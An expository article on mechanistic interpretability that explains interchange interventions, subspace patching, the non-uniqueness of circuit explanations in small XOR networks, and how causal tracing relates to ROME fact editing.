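# When a variable inside a neural network has no unique place to intervene

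## Variables, sites and interchange interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers can record and overwrite every activation, so in a sense they already know all the causal facts. However, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that facts at this level are not transparent to people. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description, an algorithm that reaches the answer through a few meaningful quantities called high-level variables, such as whether two words match, who received a gift, or what the carry digit is in a sum.

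If a network uses one of an algorithm's variables, its output would have changed as the algorithm predicts had that variable taken another value. This is easy to check for an algorithm on paper, where each variable has its own line, because we can change the value on that line and run the rest. In a network, someone must first choose which of its numbers stand for the variable, and this choice is the site of the intervention. The site may be a few neurons, a whole layer at one word of a sentence, or a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Often several sites pass the same test, and interventions at those sites can then give different answers about what would have happened if the variable had been different.

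### Two runs and one swap

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a source input and saves its activations, then runs it on a base input and replaces the activations at the site with those from the source run. The later layers recompute as usual, and the researcher compares the result with the output the base input gives without the intervention.

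*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates activation patching with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a patch copies activity from "The Louvre is in" and moves the answer towards "Paris", it has changed activity that depends on the landmark. If the source is instead an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, patching picks out activity that depends on the language. The variable being tested therefore depends on the pair of inputs, and a patch gives no information about anything the two inputs share. Ablation is less precise. It replaces the activity with zeros, an average, or the value from an unrelated input, and the result can depend on which replacement the researcher picks.

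We predict the output of the patched run by making the same swap in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use the hierarchical equality task as their worked example. The input is four objects, and the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes *left*, whether the first two objects are equal, and *right*, whether the last two are equal, then compares them. On the base input A, A, B, C, *left* is True and *right* is False, so the output is False. On the source input B, A, C, C, *left* is False. Putting that value of *left* into the base run makes both variables False, so the output becomes True. If a group of neurons stands for *left*, then replacing its activity in the base run with its activity from the source run should also change the network's answer from False to True.

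An alignment map specifies which part of the network's activity stands for each variable, and which activity counts as each value. For a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, the map assigns four of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer to *left* and the other four to *right*. Three possible objects give 81 inputs, and therefore 6,561 pairs of base and source. The network and the algorithm agree on every pair, whichever variable is swapped, and also when the two variables take their values from different sources. The algorithm is therefore a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on its variables and on the matching parts of the network have matching effects.

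Trained networks seldom agree so perfectly, and researchers report a score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For *n* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

IIA = (1/n) × the number of pairs for which [network's output on *b*, with the site set to its activity on *s*] = [algorithm's output on *b*, with the variable set to its value on *s*].

If base and source are always the same input, no swap changes anything and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Muratore and Mathis (2026) also observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only the algorithm's answer after the swap, not the algorithm's variables or mechanisms. A high IIA therefore supports a proposed match on the input pairs that researchers tried, but as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT*, it does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

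### Directions as sites

A variable need not occupy neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "p and q" for two input bits. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network performs the task perfectly. Its output is True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both bits are 1. Suppose h₁ stands for p. Take the base p = 0, q = 1, with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source p = 1, q = 1, with hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Setting p to 1 in the base should make the output True. But copying only h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays False and h₁ fails the test.

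The two bits are both there, in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. When p goes from 0 to 1 the hidden state moves along the direction (0.94, 0.34), so that direction is the thing to swap. In general, a subspace swap replaces the base state h_b by

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_s is the source state and the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length one. The factor Pᵀ measures how far the two states differ along those directions, and P turns the measurements back into a change of the state. Everything perpendicular to P keeps its base value. With P = (0.94, 0.34), the base state above becomes (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the output is True.

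With a different source, p = 1 and q = 0, swapping along P and copying the whole hidden state give different outputs. Copying the whole state, called whole-state patching, brings over q = 0 along with p = 1, so the network outputs False, as it does for the source. Swapping along P changes p but leaves q at 1, so the network outputs True, as the algorithm predicts. Whole-state patching requires no learning, but it cannot separate two variables that share a state.

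In a trained network, nobody knows the tilt in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, finds it by gradient descent. The researcher fixes a layer and a number of dimensions, freezes the network, and lets the optimiser rotate the directions until swaps along them produce the algorithm's predicted outputs. On a network trained for hierarchical equality, DAS reached an IIA of up to 1.00 in the first layer, while alignments with whole neurons reached at most 0.73. DAS also has a much larger set of candidates, since any direction in the layer can be a site, and researchers disagree about how much freedom an alignment map should have.

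### Sites in a language model

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, in which information persists unless a later layer removes it. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because the model would behave exactly the same if one rotated the whole space and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match. Choosing a site in the residual stream therefore means choosing a layer, a position and a set of directions.

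Attention heads move information between positions. They are components that read from the residual stream at one token and write to it at another. A circuit is a subset of such components, or of the connections among them, that is thought to produce a particular behaviour.

A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "Anna and Ben went out; Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". The algorithm is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of more than 100,000 such sentences. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some detect that a name has occurred before,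 others make later heads attend less to that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it, replacing their activity with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names.

Even here, the choice of source sentence determines what a patch can find. If we change the second half to "Anna gave a drink to", the right answer changes from Anna, who is named first in the sentence, to Ben, who is named second, so the indirect object's name and position both change. If we instead swap the two names throughout, so that the sentence begins "Ben and Anna" and Anna does the giving, the answer is again Ben, but the indirect object is still named first. Only the second pair of sentences isolates activity that depends on the name alone.

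### One bit in two places

Suppose two networks each copy a single input bit x to two units, a and b. One network outputs "a or b" and the other outputs "a and b". In an ordinary run, a and b are always equal, so both networks output x and testing on inputs cannot tell them apart. The high-level algorithm has one variable with the value of x, and its output equals that variable.

If x = 0 in the base and x = 1 in the source, patching a alone produces the state a = 1, b = 0. An OR gate then outputs 1, which flips the answer, but an AND gate still outputs 0. If x = 1 in the base and x = 0 in the source, the same patch produces a = 0, b = 1. The OR gate still outputs 1, and the AND gate's output changes to 0. By symmetry, patching b alone gives the same outputs.

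| Gate | Site | Base 0, source 1 | Base 1, source 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | a alone | output flips to 1 | output stays 1 |
| OR | b alone | output flips to 1 | output stays 1 |
| OR | a and b | output flips to 1 | output flips to 0 |
| AND | a alone | output stays 0 | output flips to 0 |
| AND | b alone | output stays 0 | output flips to 0 |
| AND | a and b | output flips to 1 | output flips to 0 |

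Researchers usually patch between a clean input, on which the behaviour of interest appears, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. Denoising copies activity from the clean run into the corrupted run to check whether the behaviour returns. Noising copies activity from the corrupted run into the clean run to check whether the behaviour breaks. If x = 1 is the clean input, the third column of the table shows denoising and the fourth shows noising. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use AND and OR gates to make the same point, read denoising as a test of whether the activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither property implies the other, since each copy is sufficient but not necessary in the OR network, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND network.

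IIA does not remove the difficulty. There are four ordered pairs of base and source. On the two pairs with equal inputs, the patch inserts the value already there, so the network and the algorithm agree automatically. On the other two, the network with a single copy patched agrees with the algorithm once and disagrees once. IIA is therefore 75% for a and for b under either gate, or 50% for each if the researcher leaves out the pairs with equal inputs. The two networks differ only in which pair produces the disagreement, and the average does not show this. For the site that contains both units, IIA is 100% on any selection of pairs.

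Each result is correct on its own. Patching a alone makes a and b unequal, which no input ever does, and the output then depends on a gate that ordinary inputs never exercise. Supposing that a had been 1 is different from supposing that x had been 1, so it is a mistake to treat a result about one copy as a result about the variable.

Real networks contain arrangements like this. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2, other heads that do not normally copy the name began copying it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such backup heads to an OR gate, though the compensation is only partial. In one measurement they cite, the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the original component's effect was still visible but looked less important than it was.

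### Complete cuts

Patching both units works under either gate because x has no other route to the output. A complete cut is a set of sites through which all of the input's influence must pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that whole-state patching at a complete cut changes the output by exactly as much as replacing the whole input would. This follows because everything after the cut depends only on the activity at the cut and on things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights. Once the activity at the cut comes from the source run, the output must be the source run's output.

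In a transformer, all positions of one layer together form a complete cut if the two inputs have the same length and line up token by token, and each layer reads only from the one before. The last layer's output at the final position, from which the model computes its next-token prediction, is also a complete cut. A single position in one layer, which is what most published patching maps use, is only a partial cut, and its effect can be smaller or larger than the total effect. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word alone at an early layer moves the answer about half as far as patching the entire layer. The two words act there more like terms in a sum than like inputs to a gate. In Pythia-410m, another small language model, patching the adjective and verb positions at two middle layers moved the answer by 120% and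 122% of the full effect, so a mixture of base and source activity moved the output further than the source input itself did.

Every layer of a transformer is a complete cut, so patching all positions is certain to succeed at every layer, whatever the network computes there. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the residual stream at a single position, and its appendix describes the all-position version as uninformative.

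### One value at many layers

Copies can also follow one another in sequence. Suppose layer 1 writes the bit x into the residual stream at some word, and layers 2, 3 and 4 leave it unchanged. In layer 5 an attention head copies it to the final position, and the output depends only on that copy. Patching the word's state after layer 1, 2, 3 or 4 flips the output, in both directions. Patching it after layer 5 has no effect on the output, even though the bit is still there, because the head has already read it. From layer 5 onwards, the place to patch is the final position.

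Here all four early sites give the right answer, so an interchange intervention gives no reason to prefer one. The interventions still differ, because a patch after layer 3 leaves the base value in place at layers 1 and 2. If another head had read the bit in layer 2 and passed it on by a separate path, a patch after layer 1 would have changed what both heads read, while a patch after layer 3 would have changed only what the later head read.

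A language model shows the same pattern, but with a more gradual change. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines a model that has to pick the correct description for a name. The experiment swaps the name in the prompt, copies activity from the original run into the swapped run, and records how much of the preference for the correct description returns, where 1 means full recovery. On one set of prompts, copying the states at the name tokens restored 0.93 at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, then 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24. By layer 16 the information had reached another group of tokens, the markers, and copying the marker states at any later layer fully restored the preference. The gradual fall at the name tokens suggests that the model reads the name in more than one step. Copying the states of names, markers and descriptions together restored at least 0.86 at every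 layer, much as patching both units does in the two-copy network.

The IOI task has this serial structure too. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched GPT-2's residual stream at each layer and position, and found that information about a name starts at the name's token, travels forward in the residual stream, and reaches the final position in the late layers.

### Presence, place and consequence

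A variable can be represented in a network without having any effect on the output. The usual test for representation is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the later layers may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. Similarly, a probe would perfectly recover the bit that stays in the residual stream after layer 5, but changing that bit would not affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same mismatch in the final layer of image models that count objects, where probes could recover the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. It found the reverse in the middle layers, where patching the object tokens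 flipped predictions although probes recovered little about the count.

A variable need not have a single location. In the two-copy network, the bit is at both a and b. In the serial network, it is at one word's position through four successive layers and then at another position. A probe and a patch can also produce different lists of locations.

A third question is what would happen if the variable changed. To answer it, we have to specify whether one copy changes or all of them do, from which layer on, and in which direction. In the two-copy network, the answer for changing a alone is opposite under the two gates, and reversing the direction of the patch reverses the answer for each gate. If every copy of x changes, the answer is the same for all four combinations of gate and direction, and we can reach it without deciding whether the bit is really at a or at b.

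## A small XOR network with many valid explanations

The network with one bit in two places was designed that way, but in a trained network, nobody knows beforehand how many explanations will pass the tests, and a researcher who finds one usually has no reason to look for others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation and check each one. The main task was XOR (exclusive or), which takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds.

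Méloux and colleagues borrow the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters. For example, if y = (a + b)x, data on x and y can determine the sum a + b, but never a and b separately. For a network, they ask whether exactly one explanation passes once researchers have fixed the behaviour to explain and the tests that an explanation must pass. An explanation here consists of an algorithm and its location in the network, and either could fail to be unique.

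### Two search orders

Many researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI task, and then work out what its parts compute. Méloux and colleagues call this "where-then-what". A circuit passes if its circuit error is zero, which for XOR means it gives the right answer on all four inputs. An interpretation of the circuit assigns logic gates to its neurons and specifies which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The interpretation passes if the mapping is consistent, meaning the activations, once translated into 0s and 1s, always match the values the gates would compute.

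Suppose a circuit computes the XOR of two bits, p and q, using two hidden neurons. The first has the activation p + q, and the second is 1 only when both bits are 1. The output neuron subtracts twice the second activation from the first, and any result above 0.5 counts as 1. The first neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", it is an OR gate, and the circuit computes "OR and not AND". Counting only 2 as "on" makes it a second AND gate, but this mapping is inconsistent because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) then have the same hidden values and need different outputs.

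Even under the consistent reading, the output neuron could be computing "OR and not AND" or "OR differs from AND". These functions give different outputs only when the AND neuron is 1 and the OR neuron is 0. No input produces that combination, so we cannot tell the functions apart using ordinary inputs. In a trained network, a neuron can have a different activation on each input, which allows more ways to divide its values into 0s and 1s.

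The alternative, "what-then-where", starts with the algorithm. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm and searches for neurons that could represent its variables, much as DAS searches for directions. A mapping passes if its IIA is 1. This test can separate some algorithms that give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. In the circuit above, we can run the input 0, 0 with the AND neuron's value from 1, 1. The result is −2, which counts as 0, so "OR and not AND" passes and "OR differs from AND" fails.

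Listing every candidate circuit is practical only for tiny networks. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections, so 262,144 subsets of them could be a circuit. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, there are 130 connections, and the number of subsets has 40 digits.

### Counts for one network

In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, which gives about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The search that started from algorithms found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 1, even though it considered only two candidate algorithms. A mapping is minimal if removing any neuron makes it fail, so the 159 do not include mappings padded with irrelevant neurons.

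The smaller total does not show that IIA is hundreds of times more selective, because one search allowed any interpretation in terms of logic gates, while the other began with two algorithms. A longer list might have produced more mappings. But the 159 perfect mappings show that an IIA of 1 does not identify a unique location, even when the researcher has almost no choice of algorithm.

### Two perfect explanations that disagree

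We can build a network by hand in which two explanations both have an IIA of 1 but disagree about a counterfactual. All its neurons are either 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has three neurons: *only-p* is 1 if p is the only bit that is 1, *only-q* is 1 if q is the only bit that is 1, and *both* is 1 if both bits are. The second hidden layer has two neurons, *either* and *not-both*:

either = 1 if only-p + only-q + both ≥ 1, otherwise 0  
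not-both = 1 if only-p + only-q − both ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The output is 1 if *either* and *not-both* are both 1.

| p, q | only-p | only-q | both | either | not-both | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

According to the "only-one" explanation, the network outputs 1 if *only-p* or *only-q* is 1. If either of these neurons is 1, the two neurons in the second layer are 1, whatever the value of *both*. If *only-p* and *only-q* are 0, exactly one neuron in the second layer is 1, and the output is 0. Every swap of *only-p* or *only-q* therefore gives the output the algorithm predicts, and IIA is 1.

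In the "OR-and-NAND" explanation, the network outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 (OR) and the bits are not both 1 (NAND). The output neuron computes exactly this from *either* and *not-both*, so IIA is again 1.

Now suppose the input is 1, 1, for which the output is 0, and we want to know what the output would be if the network had not detected that both bits are 1. In the OR-and-NAND explanation, the NAND variable would change to 1 while the OR variable stayed at 1, so the output would change to 1. In the only-one explanation, the output depends only on *only-p* and *only-q*, which would both still be 0, so the output would stay 0.

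An experiment could confirm either prediction, depending on which layer it changes, because two layers of the network represent whether both bits are 1. Replacing *not-both* with its value from the input 0, 0 changes the output to 1. Replacing *both* with its value from the same input also switches off *either*, which was on only because of *both*, so the output stays at 0.

Looking for circuits in this network gives yet another description. The two hidden layers are joined by six connections, so there are 64 ways to keep or delete them, where a deleted connection contributes zero. Twelve of the 64 give the right output on all four inputs. All twelve keep the connections from *only-p* and *only-q* to *either*. The connections from *only-p* and *only-q* to *not-both* are optional. The two connections from *both* are also optional, except that a circuit that keeps the one to *either* must also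 keep the one to *not-both*.

The smallest of the twelve circuits keeps two of the six connections. In it, *not-both* is always 1, and *either* computes XOR because it is 0 on the input 1, 1. In the intact network, *either* is 1 on that input and computes OR. The smallest circuit therefore gives the right output on every input but is an inaccurate description of *either*.

### Rivals and repeated values

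The 159 mappings may not all be rivals in this sense, because the number of mappings also rises when a network carries a value forward unchanged. Suppose we extend the hand-built network with two layers that copy *either* and *not-both*. Each of these variables now appears in three layers, so the OR-and-NAND explanation has nine minimal mappings instead of one. All nine have an IIA of 1. They are not rivals, because they give the same output for any change to OR or NAND, like the early sites in the serial network.

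Relabelling can also inflate the number of explanations. A neuron that computes NAND computes AND if you swap the labels "on" and "off" for its output. If a search counts both labellings, each such neuron doubles the total without adding a new claim about the network.

Copies and labels don't account for every case, since Méloux and colleagues also found different algorithms that fit the same network. But even different algorithms may be successive steps in one longer computation. In the hand-built network, a description that includes all five hidden neurons would contain both explanations and correctly predict the results of both swaps on which they seem to disagree. The explanations conflict only when someone presents one of them as the whole explanation and asks about "both bits are 1" without naming a layer.

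Counting the rival explanations would require grouping the mappings that give the same answers to the same counterfactuals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* studies the related problem of determining whether two models share an interpretation that nobody has written down. Without such a grouping, the 159 mappings are good evidence that the location is not unique, but weak evidence about how often a researcher who picked one of them would predict wrongly.

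### Network size and task difficulty

Larger networks had many more explanations. Across the sizes that Méloux and colleagues tried, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Changing the length of training or adding noise did not eliminate the multiple explanations. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but usually still more than one. This is plausibly because a network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons that could duplicate a value or replace another neuron.

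A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, looked for the conditions under which equivalent circuits arise by training small networks on Boolean tasks and varying their architecture and training. Wider hidden layers again produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. As the tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, with more redundant circuits.

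If an easy task leaves one causal pathway but many circuits, then many of those circuits are probably variants of the same explanation rather than rivals, like the circuits in the hand-built network that differ only in whether they keep an unnecessary connection. XOR on two bits is about as easy as a task can be while still requiring a hidden layer, so the largest circuit counts may come from the setting where they are the least reliable guide to the number of rival explanations.

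The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compared separately trained networks and found that larger ones resembled each other more in their behaviour, internal dynamics and weights. A larger network can still contain more valid circuits, because similarity between networks is a different measure from the number of circuits within one.

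Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute much of the multiplicity of valid circuits to OR gates. They divide the junctions in a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and "adders", where the effects of the inputs sum. A circuit that reproduces the output needs every input to an AND gate or an adder, but only one input to each OR gate. The search for a small circuit therefore keeps one input to each OR gate, chosen arbitrarily, and deletes the rest. If a network had ten OR gates with two inputs each, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits that reproduce the output perfectly.

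### Ways to narrow the choice

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. This seems right for the network with copied layers, where any of the nine mappings can be used to change the output. Accepting any such explanation is riskier for the original hand-built network. An engineer who tried to change the output on the input 1, 1 by switching off the neuron *both* would fail, even though that neuron perfectly tracks whether both bits are 1. Méloux and colleagues regard non-uniqueness as a problem if an explanation is meant to provide understanding.

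Another response is to add criteria, most obviously sparsity, a preference for explanations with fewer parts. Méloux and colleagues do not think sparsity alone is enough. Several circuits can tie for the smallest, as happens with OR gates. A unique smallest circuit can also be misleading, as in the hand-built network, where deleting unnecessary connections changed what *either* computes. Training a network to be sparse does not help much either. The workshop paper reports only a weak correlation between uniqueness and methods that induce sparsity, such as L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of a network's weights.

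*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a more careful version of the preference for simplicity, based on minimum description length. It ranks explanations by the number of bits needed to write them down plus the number needed to correct their errors about the model's behaviour, with fewer being better. An explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component it covers does, within a chosen tolerance. With zero tolerance, this requirement would rule out the smallest circuit in the hand-built network as an account of the neuron *either*. But description length depends on the language used to write the explanation, and two explanations can still have the same length.

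Chen and colleagues instead use completeness, which requires that removing the circuit from the network destroys the behaviour. As with noising in the two-copy network, removing one input breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate. The smallest complete circuit therefore contains every input to an OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. A circuit that both reproduces the output and is complete must include every input to both kinds of gate.

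Chen and colleagues run a noising search, which finds all the inputs to AND gates, and a denoising search, which finds all the inputs to OR gates. Both find the inputs to adders, so comparing the two results also shows which kind of gate each connection belongs to. But they assume that each gate connects directly to the output, and the gates are harder to separate when they feed into one another.

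Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing explanations against several criteria at once. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online post, does this for a small XOR network. It treats a candidate circuit as one component and everything else as its environment, then patches each of them in both directions between a clean and a corrupted run. Several candidates had perfect scores when the experiment patched the circuit itself. When it patched the environment, one set of neurons scored highest both on completeness and on whether the behaviour survived a corrupted environment. However, different sets of connections among those neurons still had identical scores, so the extra tests could not determine which connections belonged in the explanation.

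There may also be no reasonable set of criteria that always narrows the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues point out that some sciences have several valid theories at once, and that mechanistic interpretability may be underdetermined in the same way.

### From toy networks to larger ones

The results about XOR may not carry over to networks that people actually use. In the small networks, learning several gates reduced the number of explanations, while greater size increased it. A language model has to learn many things at once, but it is also much wider and deeper, and the experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

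Méloux and colleagues also studied a more realistic task, using a network that classifies digits. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. This shows that the problem is not limited to logic gates, but a classifier's last layers are still a small and unusually simple part of a network.

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so researchers either find a few alternatives or study a small part exhaustively. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pre-trained models.

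Such alternatives may still be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models always had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, with tokens that ranged from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. Connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

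To check that their tests could detect circuits that work differently, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. This makes it more credible that the Pythia circuits were variants of one computation, at least at the level of connections between components. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

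## Factual recall: tracing, editing and alternative layer paths

A language model has only a few dozen layers, so researchers can test each one, which they cannot do with its circuits. Much of this work concerns how models recall facts. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store that connection somewhere in its weights, and an engineer who knew where could correct it if it were wrong or out of date. However, the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact are often not the best ones to edit to correct it, and researchers can make a model reach the same answer through different sets of layers.

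### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising in which the researcher corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The researcher then restores the activity at one site to its value from the clean run. The effect of the site is

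P(Seattle | noisy subject, site restored) − P(Seattle | noisy subject).

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Recovery also peaked in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from those states. The earlier peak came mainly from the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

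Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token. They conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, the layer where causal tracing finds the largest effect may not be where the model stores the fact.

The peaks are also less precise than a layer number suggests. One MLP contributes too little to recover the answer, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLPs in ten adjacent layers at a time. The peak also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced GPT-2 XL's recall of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and to layer 20 with a third wording. These were only a few prompts, used to demonstrate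 a software tool. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tested the model Mixtral more systematically and found a similar result. Layer 19 had the largest effect in the initial search, but layer 21 did slightly better on held-out facts, so the paper treats layer 19 as part of a broader band.

### Tracing peaks and edit success

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. They treat the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. It receives a vector k that identifies the subject, called the key, and returns Wk, which carries what the layer recalls about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they use gradient descent to find a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at the last subject token. They then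 replace W with

W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and is used to minimise the edit's effect on the outputs for other keys. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit.

This seemed to confirm the tracing results, but a successful edit at one layer does not show that edits elsewhere would fail. Hase, Bansal and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already recalled correctly, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this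 model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effect well outside the layers that people usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's edit success, and that adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. This comparison is a little unfair to tracing, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. The variance explained by layer therefore probably comes mostly from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

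Tracing explained slightly more in their other experiments, which used four editing methods and added four tasks: erasing a fact, strengthening it, replacing it with the model's answer for a noisy subject, and forcing the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. The last task has the same input and target as tracing, yet tracing added only about 3% there, and an engineer would have done better to ignore it and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

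Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, traces six models and, in each, edits the seven adjacent layers with the largest combined effect.

### Restoring one run and changing every run

Tracing and editing test different counterfactuals. Tracing restores the model's own activity at a site during a single run, so it measures how much that activity helps when the input is damaged. An edit changes the weights, which affects every future run in which the layer receives a similar key. The inserted value also differs, because ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer instead of reusing the model's own activity.

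Tracing and editing can point to different layers. Suppose the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 each add one unit of evidence for Seattle at the last token of "Space Needle". The MLP in layer 8 adds nothing, and an attention head in layer 10 copies the city with the most evidence to the end of the prompt. If noise wipes out all three units, restoring layer 4's MLP brings back one, and restoring layer 8's brings back none. But if we edit layer 8's MLP to add four units for Paris whenever it receives this subject, the answer changes to Paris. The edit works at layer 8 even though the model gets its evidence from layers 3 to 5 in an ordinary run.

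Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found this kind of mismatch in one of two models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The rank correlation between a layer's average tracing effect and the success of edits at that layer was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effects had faded. Causal tracing is probably not at fault, because two other ways of locating the fact had correlations of at least 0.90 with tracing in both models. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because an average over facts can identify a good region of the network without predicting which layer is best for a particular fact.

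The best layer to edit also depends on the editing method. *Behemoth* (2026) found that, in models trained on synthetic facts, activation patching pointed to the first layer's MLP at the subject token. ROME worked best there, but fine-tuning preserved the model's accuracy best when applied to the last layers.

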